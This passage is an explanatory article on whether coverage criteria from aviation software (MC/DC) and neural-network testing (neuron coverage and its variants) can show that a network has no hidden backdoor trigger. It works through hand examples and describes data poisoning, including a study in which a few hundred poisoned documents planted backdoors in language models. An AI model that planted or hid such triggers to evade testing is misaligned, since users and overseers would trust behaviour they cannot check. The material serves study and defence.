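# Neuron Coverage and Structural Test Criteria as Evidence Against Hidden Triggers in Neural Networks

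## What structural coverage is for, and what a hidden trigger is

Structural coverage is the share of a program's internal elements that a test suite has exercised. The test suite is the set of inputs used for the measurement. A coverage criterion defines which elements count, such as statements, branches, or the separate conditions inside a logical expression. Each thing the criterion requires the tests to exercise is a coverage obligation. If a program has 200 statements and the tests execute 180 of them, its statement coverage is 90%.

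Engineers mostly use structural coverage to judge how thoroughly they have tested software. In aviation, they also use it to help find code that does something not in the requirements. Researchers have since applied the idea to neural networks, counting artificial neurons instead of lines and branches of code.

A neural network can contain a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Tests on ordinary inputs may therefore miss it. Coverage helps aviation engineers find unrequested code, so a high coverage score for a network can look like evidence that the network has no backdoor. How well this inference holds depends partly on what engineers learn from coverage in ordinary software.

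### Coverage analysis in aviation

Manufacturers of airborne software usually seek regulatory approval by complying with DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. The standards bodies RTCA, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, published it jointly in December 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013 (Holloway, 2015, *Explicate '78*). It updates DO-178B, from 1992, without rewriting it, so explanations of the older document still apply to most of what follows. A safety assessment of the whole system assigns each piece of software a level, from A, for software whose failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing, to E, for which DO-178C sets no objectives.

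Engineers first write requirements, derive tests from them, and check that every requirement has adequate tests. Only then do they look at which parts of the code the tests executed. Holloway stresses in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that this last step checks whether the existing tests were thorough enough for the software's level and is not itself a form of testing. If the coverage is adequate, engineers need no further tests.

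They also cannot raise a low coverage figure by reading the code and writing inputs that reach the uncovered lines, because only tests based on requirements count towards structural coverage. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) explains that DO-178C makes this more explicit than its predecessor did.

Even when every requirement has tests, those tests may never run code that no requirement calls for, and such code could perform functions that nobody intended. The fullest explanation of how structural coverage analysis helps is in DO-248C, a companion volume of frequently asked questions and discussion papers compiled to clarify DO-178C (EASA, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*). *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) quotes the reasoning from an earlier edition.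 Requirements-based tests show that the intended functions work, and coverage analysis shows that the tests have reached all the code. Together they give "a greater level of confidence that there are no unintended functions".

When the tests leave some code unexercised, engineers have to find out why. There are four possible explanations:

- A test is missing. A requirement does call for the code, but nobody wrote a test that reaches it.
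- A requirement is missing or inadequate. The code does something the system needs, and nobody wrote the need down.
- The code is dead. It traces to no requirement, and the software does not need it.
- The code is deactivated. Engineers put it there deliberately, for example for another configuration of the aircraft, and it should not run in this one.

NASA's *SWE-189*, a handbook entry on code coverage, applies nearly the same list to NASA projects and requires the project manager to act on each of the four items. Under both NASA's guidance and DO-178C, someone must account for any line the tests don't exercise. The two differ on deactivated code. NASA defines it as code that traces to no requirement of the current system, whereas DO-178C treats it as intentional and traceable, and calls for a mechanism that keeps it from running by accident.

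### Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage

DO-178C uses three criteria, and the stricter ones apply to the more critical software.

| Software level | Structural coverage that DO-178C requires |
|---|---|
| A | statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | statement and decision |
| C | statement |
| D | none |

Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement at least once. Decision coverage requires them to make every decision evaluate to both true and false. A decision here is any Boolean expression, even outside an "if" statement, and its conditions are the parts that contain no "and", "or" or "not". In the decision "A or B", the conditions are A and B.

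Tests that meet either criterion can still miss errors. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that two tests, one with A true and B false and one with both false, give full decision coverage of "A or B". The same two tests would pass if the programmer had forgotten B.

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, closes that gap. Each condition must take both values, each decision must take both values, and the tests must show that each condition independently affects the outcome of its decision. In the classical form, engineers show this with a pair of tests that differ in one condition only and give different outcomes. For "A and B" three tests suffice:

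| Test | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | false |
| 3 | true | false | false |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B. The remaining combination, with both false, adds nothing because switching just one condition to true leaves the outcome false.

In general, MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* inputs, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report a survey of level A software from five airborne units that found two expressions with between 36 and 76 conditions. Testing all 69 billion or so combinations of 36 independent inputs would take about 22 years at a hundred tests a second, whereas MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

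The classical pairs do not work for every decision. In "(A and B) or (A and C)", the condition A occurs twice, and changing one occurrence always changes the other. DO-178C therefore also accepts a variant called masking MC/DC, in which engineers analyse the logic to show that a condition determined the outcome.

### A planted branch

Suppose a programmer writes the function that decides whether a door unlocks. The requirement is that the door opens when the PIN is correct and the account is not locked out, and stays shut otherwise. The programmer adds two lines of his own:

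```
def unlock(id, pin_ok, locked_out):
    if id == 7294016583:
        return True
    if pin_ok and not locked_out:
        return True
    return False
```

A tester who knows only the requirement writes three tests using ordinary identity numbers: correct PIN and no lockout, wrong PIN and no lockout, and correct PIN with a lockout. The door opens in the first case and stays shut in the other two, so every test passes. Random testing would hardly do better, since a million random ten-digit numbers would have about one chance in ten thousand of including the secret one.

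The three tests execute four of the five statements and produce three of the four decision outcomes. The comparison with 7294016583 was never true, so the line beneath it never ran. An engineer works through the four explanations. No requirement mentions this number, so no test is missing. The system does not need the behaviour, so no requirement is missing either. Nobody has documented the line as deactivated code for some other configuration. The remaining explanation is that the code should not be there, and the engineer has found it without guessing the secret number.

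How well this works depends on how the programmer writes the backdoor. He could put everything into one expression:

```
return (pin_ok and not locked_out) or id == 7294016583
```

The same three tests now execute every statement and make the decision come out both ways, so the analysis would find no gap at levels B and C. MC/DC, which only level A requires, would still reveal a gap because no test has shown that the comparison with the secret number affects the outcome.

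He could also move the secret out of the code. Suppose a requirement allows a few master keys, and the last part of the expression becomes "id in master_ids", with the permitted numbers in a separate file. One test with a legitimate master key exercises that condition and completes MC/DC, but it doesn't reveal an extra number in the file, because MC/DC requires tests for elements of the code, not for entries in a list. MC/DC can also miss wrong numerical constants. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a requirement to check whether x is at most 5000. Tests at −30,000 and 30,000 satisfy MC/DC, and both would still pass if the code had 500 in place of 5000. Engineers have ways to check data and constants other than structural coverage of the code. This limitation matters for neural networks because nearly everything of interest in them is a numerical constant.

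### What code coverage measures in a neural network

A neural network is a large arithmetical function that consists of many small units, the neurons, in successive layers. Each neuron takes the outputs of the neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and adds the products together with one more number, its bias:

u = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The neuron then passes the result u through a simple function, most often ReLU (the rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: v = max(0, u). The value v is the neuron's activation for that input. In a classifier, the last layer has one neuron per label, and the network's answer is the label whose neuron has the largest value. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the answers are good.

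In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) work through a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and biases of zero. For the input (0, 1), the first hidden layer computes 1, −2 and 1, which ReLU turns into the activations 1, 0 and 1. From these, the second hidden layer computes 3, −2 and 8, which ReLU turns into 3, 0 and 8.

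The program that does this is short, whatever the size of the network:

```
def classify(x):
    v = x
    for W, b in hidden_layers:
        v = maximum(0, v @ W + b)
    return argmax(v @ W_out + b_out)
```

"@" multiplies all activations in a layer by all the weights that lead out of it, and "argmax" picks the label with the largest value. A single input executes every line. The only choice is the comparison with zero inside "maximum", and the input (0, 1) has already produced both results, since some neurons came out positive and others negative. Real implementations have more lines for loading files and handling errors, but the calculation has this form.

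Replacing a clean network's weights with those of a backdoored network does not change the program's code. The same input executes the same lines, so a coverage tool reports the same figure for both networks. Sun, Huang and colleagues write in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, the later journal version of their paper, that the control flow of such a network is simplistic and cannot capture what the network learned in training. Researchers have therefore proposed defining coverage obligations on neurons and their activations instead.

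### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor in a neural network is spread over the weights, so there is no planted line of code to look for. It usually gets there through data poisoning, in which an attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger with the desired output, and the network learns the pairing during training. In image classifiers the trigger may be just a small patch of pixels, as in the early attack BadNets. A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an input that someone alters slightly after training to make the network err. Adversarial examples exist even for networks that nobody has tampered with.

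Two figures describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs (those without the trigger) that the network handles correctly. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the planted output. An attacker wants a high attack success rate, and wants high clean accuracy as well because a drop in it would show up in ordinary testing.

Poisoning has turned out to require less data than many had assumed. Earlier work on language models supposed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an implausible quantity of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with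 between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made up of the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase, and then several hundred random word fragments. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had been trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The team measured success by perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a text is according to a language model. They treated a rise of 50 after the trigger as a sign of noticeable damage, and found rises above 200.

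Gibberish is fairly harmless, and Anthropic, in its own account of the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. The team also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an existing chat model, on partly poisoned data. The model learned to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their percentage. Further training on clean data slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. All the models were far smaller than the largest in use today, so it is an extrapolation to say that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant at that scale.

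Souly and colleagues measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs containing a phrase similar but not identical to the trigger on which the model behaves normally. It stayed high for several of the language-switching models, so a tester could try a phrase close to the trigger and still see nothing unusual. They remark that typical evaluations can miss backdoors because the bad behaviour appears only under very specific conditions.

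### Two inferences, and the need for an oracle

There are two different ways to argue from coverage to backdoors.

The high-coverage inference is that if the tests exercised nearly all of the structure, they would have exercised any trigger. This is sound for the planted branch in the door program, because full decision coverage requires the comparison with 7294016583 to come out true at least once, and only the secret number can make it true. The inference depends on there being an obligation that only the trigger can meet. A neural network may have no such obligation. If the backdoor works through neurons that ordinary inputs also activate, clean tests can meet every obligation without the trigger ever appearing.

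The idle-structure inference is that elements that stayed idle through all the clean tests may belong to something hidden. This is how the engineer found the planted branch. It worked because an unexercised line of code has only a few possible explanations, and a person can read the line and check whether it traces to a requirement. Neurons don't trace to requirements, and one may stay inactive because the tests lack some ordinary kind of input or because training left it unused. To treat idle neurons as evidence of a trigger, one therefore has to know both that triggers activate them and how many idle neurons have nothing to do with any trigger.

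Evidence about one inference doesn't necessarily bear on the other. If a test suite without the trigger reaches full coverage of a backdoored network, it is a counterexample to the high-coverage inference, regardless of which neurons the triggered inputs activate. To judge the idle-structure inference, researchers have to compare each neuron's activations on clean and triggered inputs.

Even a test that contains the trigger may not expose it. Someone must also recognise that the output is wrong, which requires an oracle, a means of determining the correct output for a test. In aviation, the requirements are the oracle. According to a note quoted by Hayhurst and colleagues, code counts as exercised only if engineers have also compared its behaviour with the requirement it traces to. Suppose instead that a tester reads the door program, sees the uncovered line, writes a test with the identity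 number 7294016583 and a wrong PIN, observes that the door opens, and records "opens" as the expected result. Coverage rises to 100% and all tests pass, but the backdoor remains. According to the same source, people who write tests from the code naturally tend to make this mistake of taking what the code does as what it should do.

For an image classifier, the oracle is usually a label that a person gave to each picture. For a language model that answers in German, it would have to be a rule about which language the answer should be in. Inputs that a program generates to raise neuron coverage have no labels. If the program made an input by altering a labelled picture, a tester can reuse the original label, but only if the picture still shows the same thing.

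## How the criteria for neural networks are computed

*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) takes the main coverage criteria for neural networks from three earlier papers. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a counterpart of statement coverage, *DeepGauge* (2018) added criteria that depend on the size of an activation, and a third paper, by Sun and colleagues, adapted MC/DC.

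None of these criteria uses the correct answers, so a tester gets the same score whether the network answers the tests rightly or wrongly.

### A network with four neurons

Each criterion can be computed by hand for a very small network. The example network takes two numbers, p and q, as input and has two hidden layers, the first with neurons A and B and the second with neurons C and D.

```
A = max(0, p − q)        C = max(0, 2A − B)
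B = max(0, p + q)        D = max(0, B − A)
```

The calculations below use only the hidden neurons, not the output layer that would follow them. The test suite has three inputs. Where ReLU has turned a negative number into zero, the table gives the original in brackets.

| Test | Input (p, q) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 0 (−2) | 4 | 0 (−4) | 4 |
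| 3 | (3, 2) | 1 | 5 | 0 (−3) | 4 |

### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage (NC) has one obligation per neuron: at least one test must push the neuron's activation above a threshold t.

NC = |{n ∈ N : ∃x ∈ T, v(n, x) > t}| / |N|

Here N is the set of neurons, T is the test suite, v(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x, and vertical bars denote the number of members in a set. The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one".

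With a threshold of 0, the example scores 100%. Test 1 alone activates all four neurons, so tests 2 and 3 don't raise the score. Raising the threshold to 2 lowers the score to 75%, because A, B and D reach 3, 5 and 4 but C never gets above 1.

Some papers misprint the formula with ∀, "for every", in place of ∃. A neuron would then count only if every test activated it. In the example, only B and D would count, giving a score of 50%. Adding tests could lower such a score but never raise it, whereas coverage is supposed to rise or stay the same as tests are added. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) states the intended meaning in words: full coverage requires each hidden neuron to be positive on at least one input.

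Neuron coverage is only loosely analogous to statement coverage. A program can skip a statement, but a network computes every neuron's output on every input, so only the threshold determines which neurons count as exercised.

### Criteria based on the training range

For three of the *DeepGauge* criteria, the tester first runs the training data through the network and records the lowest and highest activation of each neuron, low(n) and high(n). Suppose the training inputs for the example were (4, 0), (1, 2) and (5, 1). They give these ranges:

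| Neuron | Training range | Activations on tests 1, 2 and 3 | Halves of the range that the tests hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 4 | 3, 0, 1 | both |
| B | 3 to 6 | 5, 4, 5 | both |
| C | 0 to 4 | 1, 0, 0 | lower |
| D | 0 to 3 | 2, 4, 4 | upper |

K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) cuts each range into k equal sections and has one obligation per section.

KMNC = (sections that at least one test hits) / (k × |N|)

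With k = 2, the tests hit six of the eight sections, so KMNC is 75%. Sun and colleagues use a stricter definition that counts a neuron as covered only if the tests hit all its sections. Only A and B qualify, so coverage under this definition is 50%.

The boundary criteria count activations outside the range seen in training. For each neuron, strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) requires one activation above the highest training value. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) requires two, one above the range and one below it.

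SNAC = |{n ∈ N : ∃x ∈ T, v(n, x) > high(n)}| / |N|

NBC = (neurons that some test pushes above high(n) + neurons that some test pushes below low(n)) / (2 × |N|)

In the example, only D leaves its range, when it reaches 4 in tests 2 and 3. SNAC is 1 in 4, or 25%, and NBC is 1 in 8, or 12.5%. No test suite could bring NBC to 100% here, because A, C and D already reach 0 in training and ReLU never outputs less than 0, so no input can push them below their ranges. The names vary between papers. Sun and colleagues, for example, use "neuron boundary coverage" for the upper boundary alone.

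A test suite of ordinary inputs that resemble the training data should have a high KMNC but very low boundary scores, such as SNAC. A high SNAC means that some test inputs activate many neurons more strongly than the training data did. These inputs may be useful rare cases or just distorted images.

### The most active neurons in a layer

Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) requires each neuron to be among the k most active in its layer on at least one test. Computing it does not require training data.

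TKNC = |{n ∈ N : ∃x ∈ T, n is among the k most active neurons of its layer on x}| / |N|

With k = 1, TKNC is 50%, because B has the highest activation in its layer on all three tests and D has the highest in the next layer. With k = 2, it is 100%, because each layer has only two neurons. Increasing k cannot lower the score, since any neuron in the top k is also in the top k + 1.

### Pairs of neurons: neural MC/DC

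The criteria so far treat each neuron separately. Sun and colleagues wanted to test how neurons in one layer affect neurons in the next, as MC/DC tests how conditions affect a decision. Each obligation is a pair of neurons in adjacent layers, with the earlier neuron as the condition and the later one as the decision. Covering a pair takes two tests.

A neuron's sign is positive if ReLU leaves its value unchanged and negative if ReLU replaces it with zero. Sign-sign coverage (SS) requires two tests between which

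- the condition neuron changes sign,
- every other neuron in the condition's layer keeps its sign, and
- the decision neuron changes sign.

Tests 1 and 2 cover the pair (A, C) because A goes from 3 to −2 before ReLU, B stays positive, and C goes from 1 to −4. They do not cover (A, D), because D is positive both times. B never changes sign, so no test covers a pair that has B as its condition. The suite covers one of the four pairs between the hidden layers, so SS is 25%.

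The other three variants replace one or both sign changes with a large change in value. The tester decides what counts as large. In the table below, it means a change by a factor of at least two.

| Variant | Condition neuron | Decision neuron | Covered in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | changes sign | changes sign | (A, C), by tests 1 and 2 |
| SV | changes sign | changes value, keeps sign | (A, D), by tests 1 and 2 |
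| VS | changes value, keeps sign | changes sign | (A, C), by tests 1 and 3 |
| VV | changes value, keeps sign | changes value, keeps sign | (A, D), by tests 1 and 3 |

In VS and VV, every neuron in the condition's layer must keep its sign. The general formula is the same for all four variants. If O is the set of pairs and f is the rule for one variant, then

M = |{α ∈ O : ∃x₁, x₂ ∈ T, f(α, x₁, x₂)}| / |O|

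SS is the closest of the four to classical MC/DC, but it isolates the condition less well. Classical MC/DC keeps the other conditions exactly the same, whereas SS only requires the other neurons to keep their signs. B drops from 5 to 4 between tests 1 and 2, but A clearly causes the change in C, because A's contribution falls by 6 while B's rises by 1. In a layer with a hundred neurons, however, small changes in many of them could flip the decision neuron while the condition neuron barely crosses zero, and the pair would still count.

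The value function can weaken the criterion further. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the decision neuron to change by a factor of 2 for SV and 5 for VV, and they admit that they chose these values empirically. For VV, they left the required change in the condition neuron unspecified, partly for speed. If a tester did the same in the example and kept the factor of 2 for the decision neuron, tests 1 and 3 would also cover (B, D), although B is 5 in both.

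There are far more pairs than neurons. One of the networks that Sun and colleagues tested has hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons. NC has 152 obligations for this network, but there are 67 × 22 + 22 × 63 = 2,860 pairs between the hidden layers alone. To reduce the number, a tester can group neurons into sets, which Sun and colleagues call features, and treat each set as one condition or decision. A set changes sign only if every neuron in it does.

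### Distance from training activations

Surprise coverage, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced in 2019, treats all the activations in a chosen layer as one point in space and measures how far a test lies from the training data. It sets no test obligations for individual neurons, and Usman and colleagues classify the underlying measure as non-structural.

The distance-based version uses distances between activations. For a test input x, the tester finds xₐ, the closest training input with the label that the network gives to x. The tester then finds x_b, the differently labelled training input closest to xₐ.

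surprise(x) = distance(x, xₐ) / distance(xₐ, x_b)

If the distance from x to xₐ is 1.5 and the distance from xₐ to x_b is 5, the surprise is 1.5/5 = 0.3. Another version estimates how densely the training activations lie around the test's activations and assigns a higher surprise where they are sparse. For either version, the tester chooses an upper limit, divides the interval from 0 to that limit into equal buckets, and counts the buckets that contain at least one test.

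surprise coverage = (buckets that at least one test falls into) / (number of buckets)

A full score means that the suite contains tests at every level of surprise up to the limit. The tests can still miss some directions away from the training data, since two tests can be equally far from it and have nothing else in common.

Odena and Goodfellow also use distance, but they measure it from the inputs their tool has already kept. A new input adds coverage if its activations lie more than a set distance from all the stored ones. This is convenient for deciding whether to keep an input, but it provides no list of test obligations, so coverage can't be given as a percentage. Sun and colleagues raise this problem, remarking that the maximum number of such neighbours in a network is unclear.

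### Scores on standard test sets

Usman and colleagues computed most of these criteria with one tool on ordinary test sets. LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 are small classifiers for MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. ResNet20 sorts the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. TinyTaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway centreline from 8 × 16 pixel images. The figures are percentages.

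| Criterion | LeNet-1 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0 | 100.0 | 96.12 | 100.0 | 67.65 |
| NC, threshold 0.2 | 61.9 | 85.66 | 100.0 | 67.65 |
| NC, threshold 0.5 | 30.95 | 74.03 | 99.16 | 61.76 |
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 23.81 | 67.05 | 13.99 | 52.94 |
| KMNC, k = 10 | 95.0 | 90.7 | 98.75 | 62.35 |
| KMNC, k = 1000 | 60.23 | 59.10 | 71.16 | 43.54 |
| TKNC, k = 10 | 88.57 | 82.40 | 65.09 | 52.06 |
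| TKNC, k = 1000 | 1.0 | 4.93 | 3.90 | 0.59 |
| NBC | 0.87 | 0.58 | 5.55 | 2.01 |
| SNAC | 0.87 | 1.16 | 6.46 | 3.21 |
| MC/DC, SS | 5.77 | 10.62 | 24.66 | 27.60 |
| MC/DC, SV | 63.46 | 8.40 | 51.58 | 28.65 |
| MC/DC, VS | 23.08 | 13.71 | 52.20 | 41.67 |
| MC/DC, VV | 100.0 | 15.23 | 99.63 | 46.88 |

The same 10,000 images can give LeNet-1 a coverage score anywhere from under 1% to 100%, depending on the criterion and its settings. A statement such as "the tests reached 95% coverage" means very little without those details.

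On LeNet-1, TKNC falls from 88.57% to 1.0% when k rises from 10 to 1000, although by definition a larger k cannot lower the score. The tool counts fewer than a thousand neurons in LeNet-1, so every neuron should be in the top thousand. The program must have computed something other than the printed definition, and the TKNC figures for k = 1000 are best disregarded.

Coverage depends on the network as well as the tests. With the same test images, VV coverage is 100% on LeNet-1 and 15.23% on LeNet-5. The number of test obligations and the difficulty of meeting them change with the architecture, so it seems hard to justify choosing between models for the same task by preferring the one with higher coverage, as Usman and colleagues suggest developers could do.

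A low score does not always mean the tests are poor. About a third of TinyTaxiNet's neurons stayed at or below zero on all 7,386 test images. Usman and colleagues read the low scores as a sign that the test set may be insufficient, but where a diagram from their tool shows a neuron that no test covered, they allow that the network may not need it. TinyTaxiNet has many idle neurons even though nobody planted a trigger in it, which weakens the inference from idle neurons to a hidden trigger.

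### Choices that change the score

On LeNet-1, neuron coverage (NC) drops from 100% to 23.81% as the activation threshold rises from 0 to 0.75. On ResNet20, almost all of the drop comes between 0.5 and 0.75. The threshold has no natural value, and one that is high for one layer may be low for another.

To make layers comparable, some tools scale the activations of each layer to the range from 0 to 1, separately for each input. The smallest activation becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. A neuron's score then depends on the other neurons in its layer. In the four-neuron network, A is always smaller than B, and C is always smaller than D, so A and C become 0 on every test. NC at threshold 0 falls from 100% to 50%, although A and C were both active in test 1. Scaling can also raise NC in a layer without ReLU. The values −3, −1 and 2 become 0, 0.4 and 1, so two neurons count as active instead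 of one.

KMNC depends on k, the number of sections into which each neuron's range is divided. Each test hits at most one section per neuron, so ten tests cannot bring KMNC above 1% when k is 1000. With 10,000 tests, full coverage is possible in principle, but most activations fall into the same few sections. This is why the score on LeNet-1 falls from 95.0% at k = 10 to 60.23% at k = 1000.

The scores depend on the data used to set each neuron's range. Suppose the training data of the four-neuron network had also included the input (2, 4), on which D reaches 6. D's range would then run from 0 to 6, and no test would exceed it. That one input would lower SNAC from 25% to 0 and raise KMNC from 75% to 87.5%, with no change to the network or the tests. A tester who profiles only a sample of the training data will usually get narrower ranges and higher boundary scores.

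If the training data contains poisoned images and the tester uses all of it to set the ranges, the ranges include the activations that the trigger caused. SNAC and NBC then count a triggered test only if it pushes a neuron further than the poisoned training images did. A tester with a trustworthy set of clean images could avoid this problem by using those to set the ranges.

Image networks usually contain convolutional layers, which slide a small filter over the image and compute one value at each position, using the same weights everywhere. The resulting grid of values is a feature map. A tester can count each position in the map as a separate neuron or the whole map as one neuron.

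Sun and colleagues count each position in a feature map as a separate neuron. One of their MNIST networks has 20 filters in its first layer, 40 in its second, and then 128 ordinary neurons, and they report 14,208 hidden neurons for it. Counting each filter once would give 188. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018), however, lists LeNet-1 with 52 neurons, which is possible only if a whole feature map counts as one neuron.

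Coverage scores can be coarse, as those from Usman and colleagues show. Their NC figures for LeNet-1 match 42, 26, 13 and 10 covered neurons out of 42. They say they applied MC/DC to feature maps, and an SS score of 5.77% is consistent with 3 covered pairs out of 52.

If a map counts as one neuron, the tool must reduce its values to a single number, for example by averaging them. Averaging can hide a small local pattern. In a 24 × 24 map, a value of 5.76 at one position and zeros everywhere else give an average of 0.01. A trigger made of a few pixels in one corner might produce this kind of local response.

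### How few inputs saturate neuron coverage

At a threshold of zero, a few inputs can be enough for a nearly full NC score. Researchers often put the number at 25. Odena and Goodfellow write that 25 randomly chosen MNIST test images gave close to 100% NC for an MNIST classifier, and they credit the result to Sun and colleagues. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon, 2019) repeats the figure from the same source. In the journal version of their paper, Sun and colleagues write only that a few inputs from the training data suffice. Both citations rely on one experiment on small digit classifiers, so the figure may not hold for other networks.

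Sun and colleagues measured ten MNIST networks using only images of the digit 0. Every network had more than 90% NC, and KMNC with two sections was also above 90%. A suite with no other digit has not tested a digit classifier, so these scores give almost no information about which tasks the tests cover. SS coverage was more informative because it rose steadily as they added more digits.

In a similar experiment, Usman and colleagues reached 100% NC at threshold 0 with 800 images of a single digit, but their SS score was 0% even with all ten digits. They had grouped neurons into feature maps, and an entire map rarely changes sign while all the others in the layer keep theirs. Whether SS distinguishes varied test suites from uniform ones therefore depends on how the tester groups the neurons.

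Sekhon reports that, at threshold 0, two inputs were enough for 100% NC on LeNet-1 because most inputs activated all its neurons. The same paper reports an average NC of only 30.5% for ten random inputs on three LeNet networks at the same threshold. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if most inputs activate all of LeNet-1's neurons, ten random inputs should bring its NC close to 100%, which alone would raise the average for the three networks above 30.5%.

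Saturation also depends on the threshold. Xie and colleagues started with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which gave ResNet-20 an NC of 7.5%, and a day of automated test generation raised it only to 10.8%. Usman and colleagues report an NC of 100% for the same type of network at threshold 0 and 13.99% at 0.75. NC is easy to saturate with a low threshold, but with a high one it can stall far below 100%. The tester then can't easily tell whether the uncovered neurons need different inputs or can never reach the threshold.

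### Generating inputs to raise coverage

When ordinary tests leave obligations unmet, a tool can search for inputs that meet them. DeepHunter, the tool that Xie and colleagues built, adapts a method from software testing called coverage-guided fuzzing, in which a program makes random changes to inputs and keeps the ones that reach something new. It works as follows:

1. The tool starts with images that the network classifies correctly, grouped into batches.
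2. It picks a batch. New batches have the highest chance, which falls with each use until it reaches a fixed minimum.
3. It makes altered copies of some of the images. It can change contrast, brightness, blur or noise, and it can shift, scale, shear or rotate the image.
4. If the network gives a copy the wrong label, the tool saves the copy as an error and sets it aside.
5. It computes the coverage of the remaining copies. If they meet new obligations, they become a new batch for further changes. Otherwise the tool discards them.

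The error check in step 4 works only if the altered image still shows the same thing as the original. The tool therefore shifts, scales, shears or rotates an image at most once. For other changes, it alters either a few pixels by any amount or many pixels by a limited amount.

Xie and colleagues ran the tool for 24 hours per criterion on seven networks. The average scores rose by very different amounts:

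| Criterion | Starting images | After generation |
|---|---|---|
| NC | 28.3% | 33.9% |
| KMNC | 28.8% | 75.8% |
| NBC | 0.4% | 10.8% |
| SNAC | 0.2% | 12.3% |
| TKNC | 41.4% | 45.6% |

The tool thus reached many activations that the starting images had not, including some beyond the training range. This does not make the tool likely to find a trigger. None of the eight transformations draws a square, for example, so a trigger consisting of a small white square in a corner would have to arise from random noise. Coverage could guide the search towards the square only if a partial version met a new obligation. If the full square did appear, it would pass the limit on changed pixels, and step 4 would expose it through the network's wrong label.

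DeepXplore uses gradients to generate test images, whereas DeepHunter relies on chance. The gradient shows how a small change to each pixel would alter a neuron's activation, so DeepXplore can change an image step by step to activate a neuron that no test has covered. At the same time, it tries to make several networks for the same task give different outputs, and it treats a difference as a sign of an error. Sekhon found that this check misses errors that all the networks share and sometimes flags correct answers. The comparison could help detect a backdoor if only one of the networks had been poisoned, but if they were all trained on the same poisoned data, they might all output the planted label.

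Obligations for pairs of neurons are harder to meet by chance, because one neuron has to change sign while the rest of its layer does not. Sun and colleagues search for suitable inputs with linear programming, which finds the best solution under linear constraints. Their tool fixes which neurons ReLU sets to zero in the relevant layers, changing only the signs the obligation requires. This makes the calculation up to the decision neuron linear, so the tool can look for the input closest to the original that covers the pair. Each search took less than a second on their MNIST networks, and the resulting test suites reached 86.7% to 100% SS coverage. For larger networks they use a gradient search, which may fail to find a suitable input even where one exists.

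## Theory: what full coverage does and does not imply

Suppose one of these searches produces a test suite that reaches 100% on some criterion, and the network answers every test correctly. If clean tests alone reach full neuron coverage (NC) at a threshold of zero, we can conclude that the network has no neuron that is active only when the trigger is present. This rules out the closest equivalent of the planted branch in the door program. But a backdoor doesn't need its own neuron, as an example with three neurons shows.

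### A wrong rule that passes every test

The network in this constructed example decides whether to approve a payment. It has three hidden neurons, each of which outputs 1 if a particular item is present and 0 otherwise: h1 detects an invoice, h2 a contract and h3 a manager's signature. The network approves the payment when 4h1 + 4h2 + 4h3 − 6 is positive. The intended rule, "h3 and (h1 or h2)", requires the signature and at least one of the two documents.

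| Test | h1, h2, h3 | 4h1 + 4h2 + 4h3 − 6 | Network | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 1 | −2 | refuse | refuse |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | approve | approve |
| 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | approve | approve |
| 4 | 1, 0, 0 | −2 | refuse | refuse |
| never run | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | approve | refuse |

All four tests pass. The next table shows what they cover.

| Neuron | Tests where it is 0 | Tests where it is 1 | Two tests that differ only in this neuron | Decision in those tests |
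|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 1 and 2 | refuse, approve |
| h2 | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 1 and 3 | refuse, approve |
| h3 | 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 and 2 | refuse, approve |

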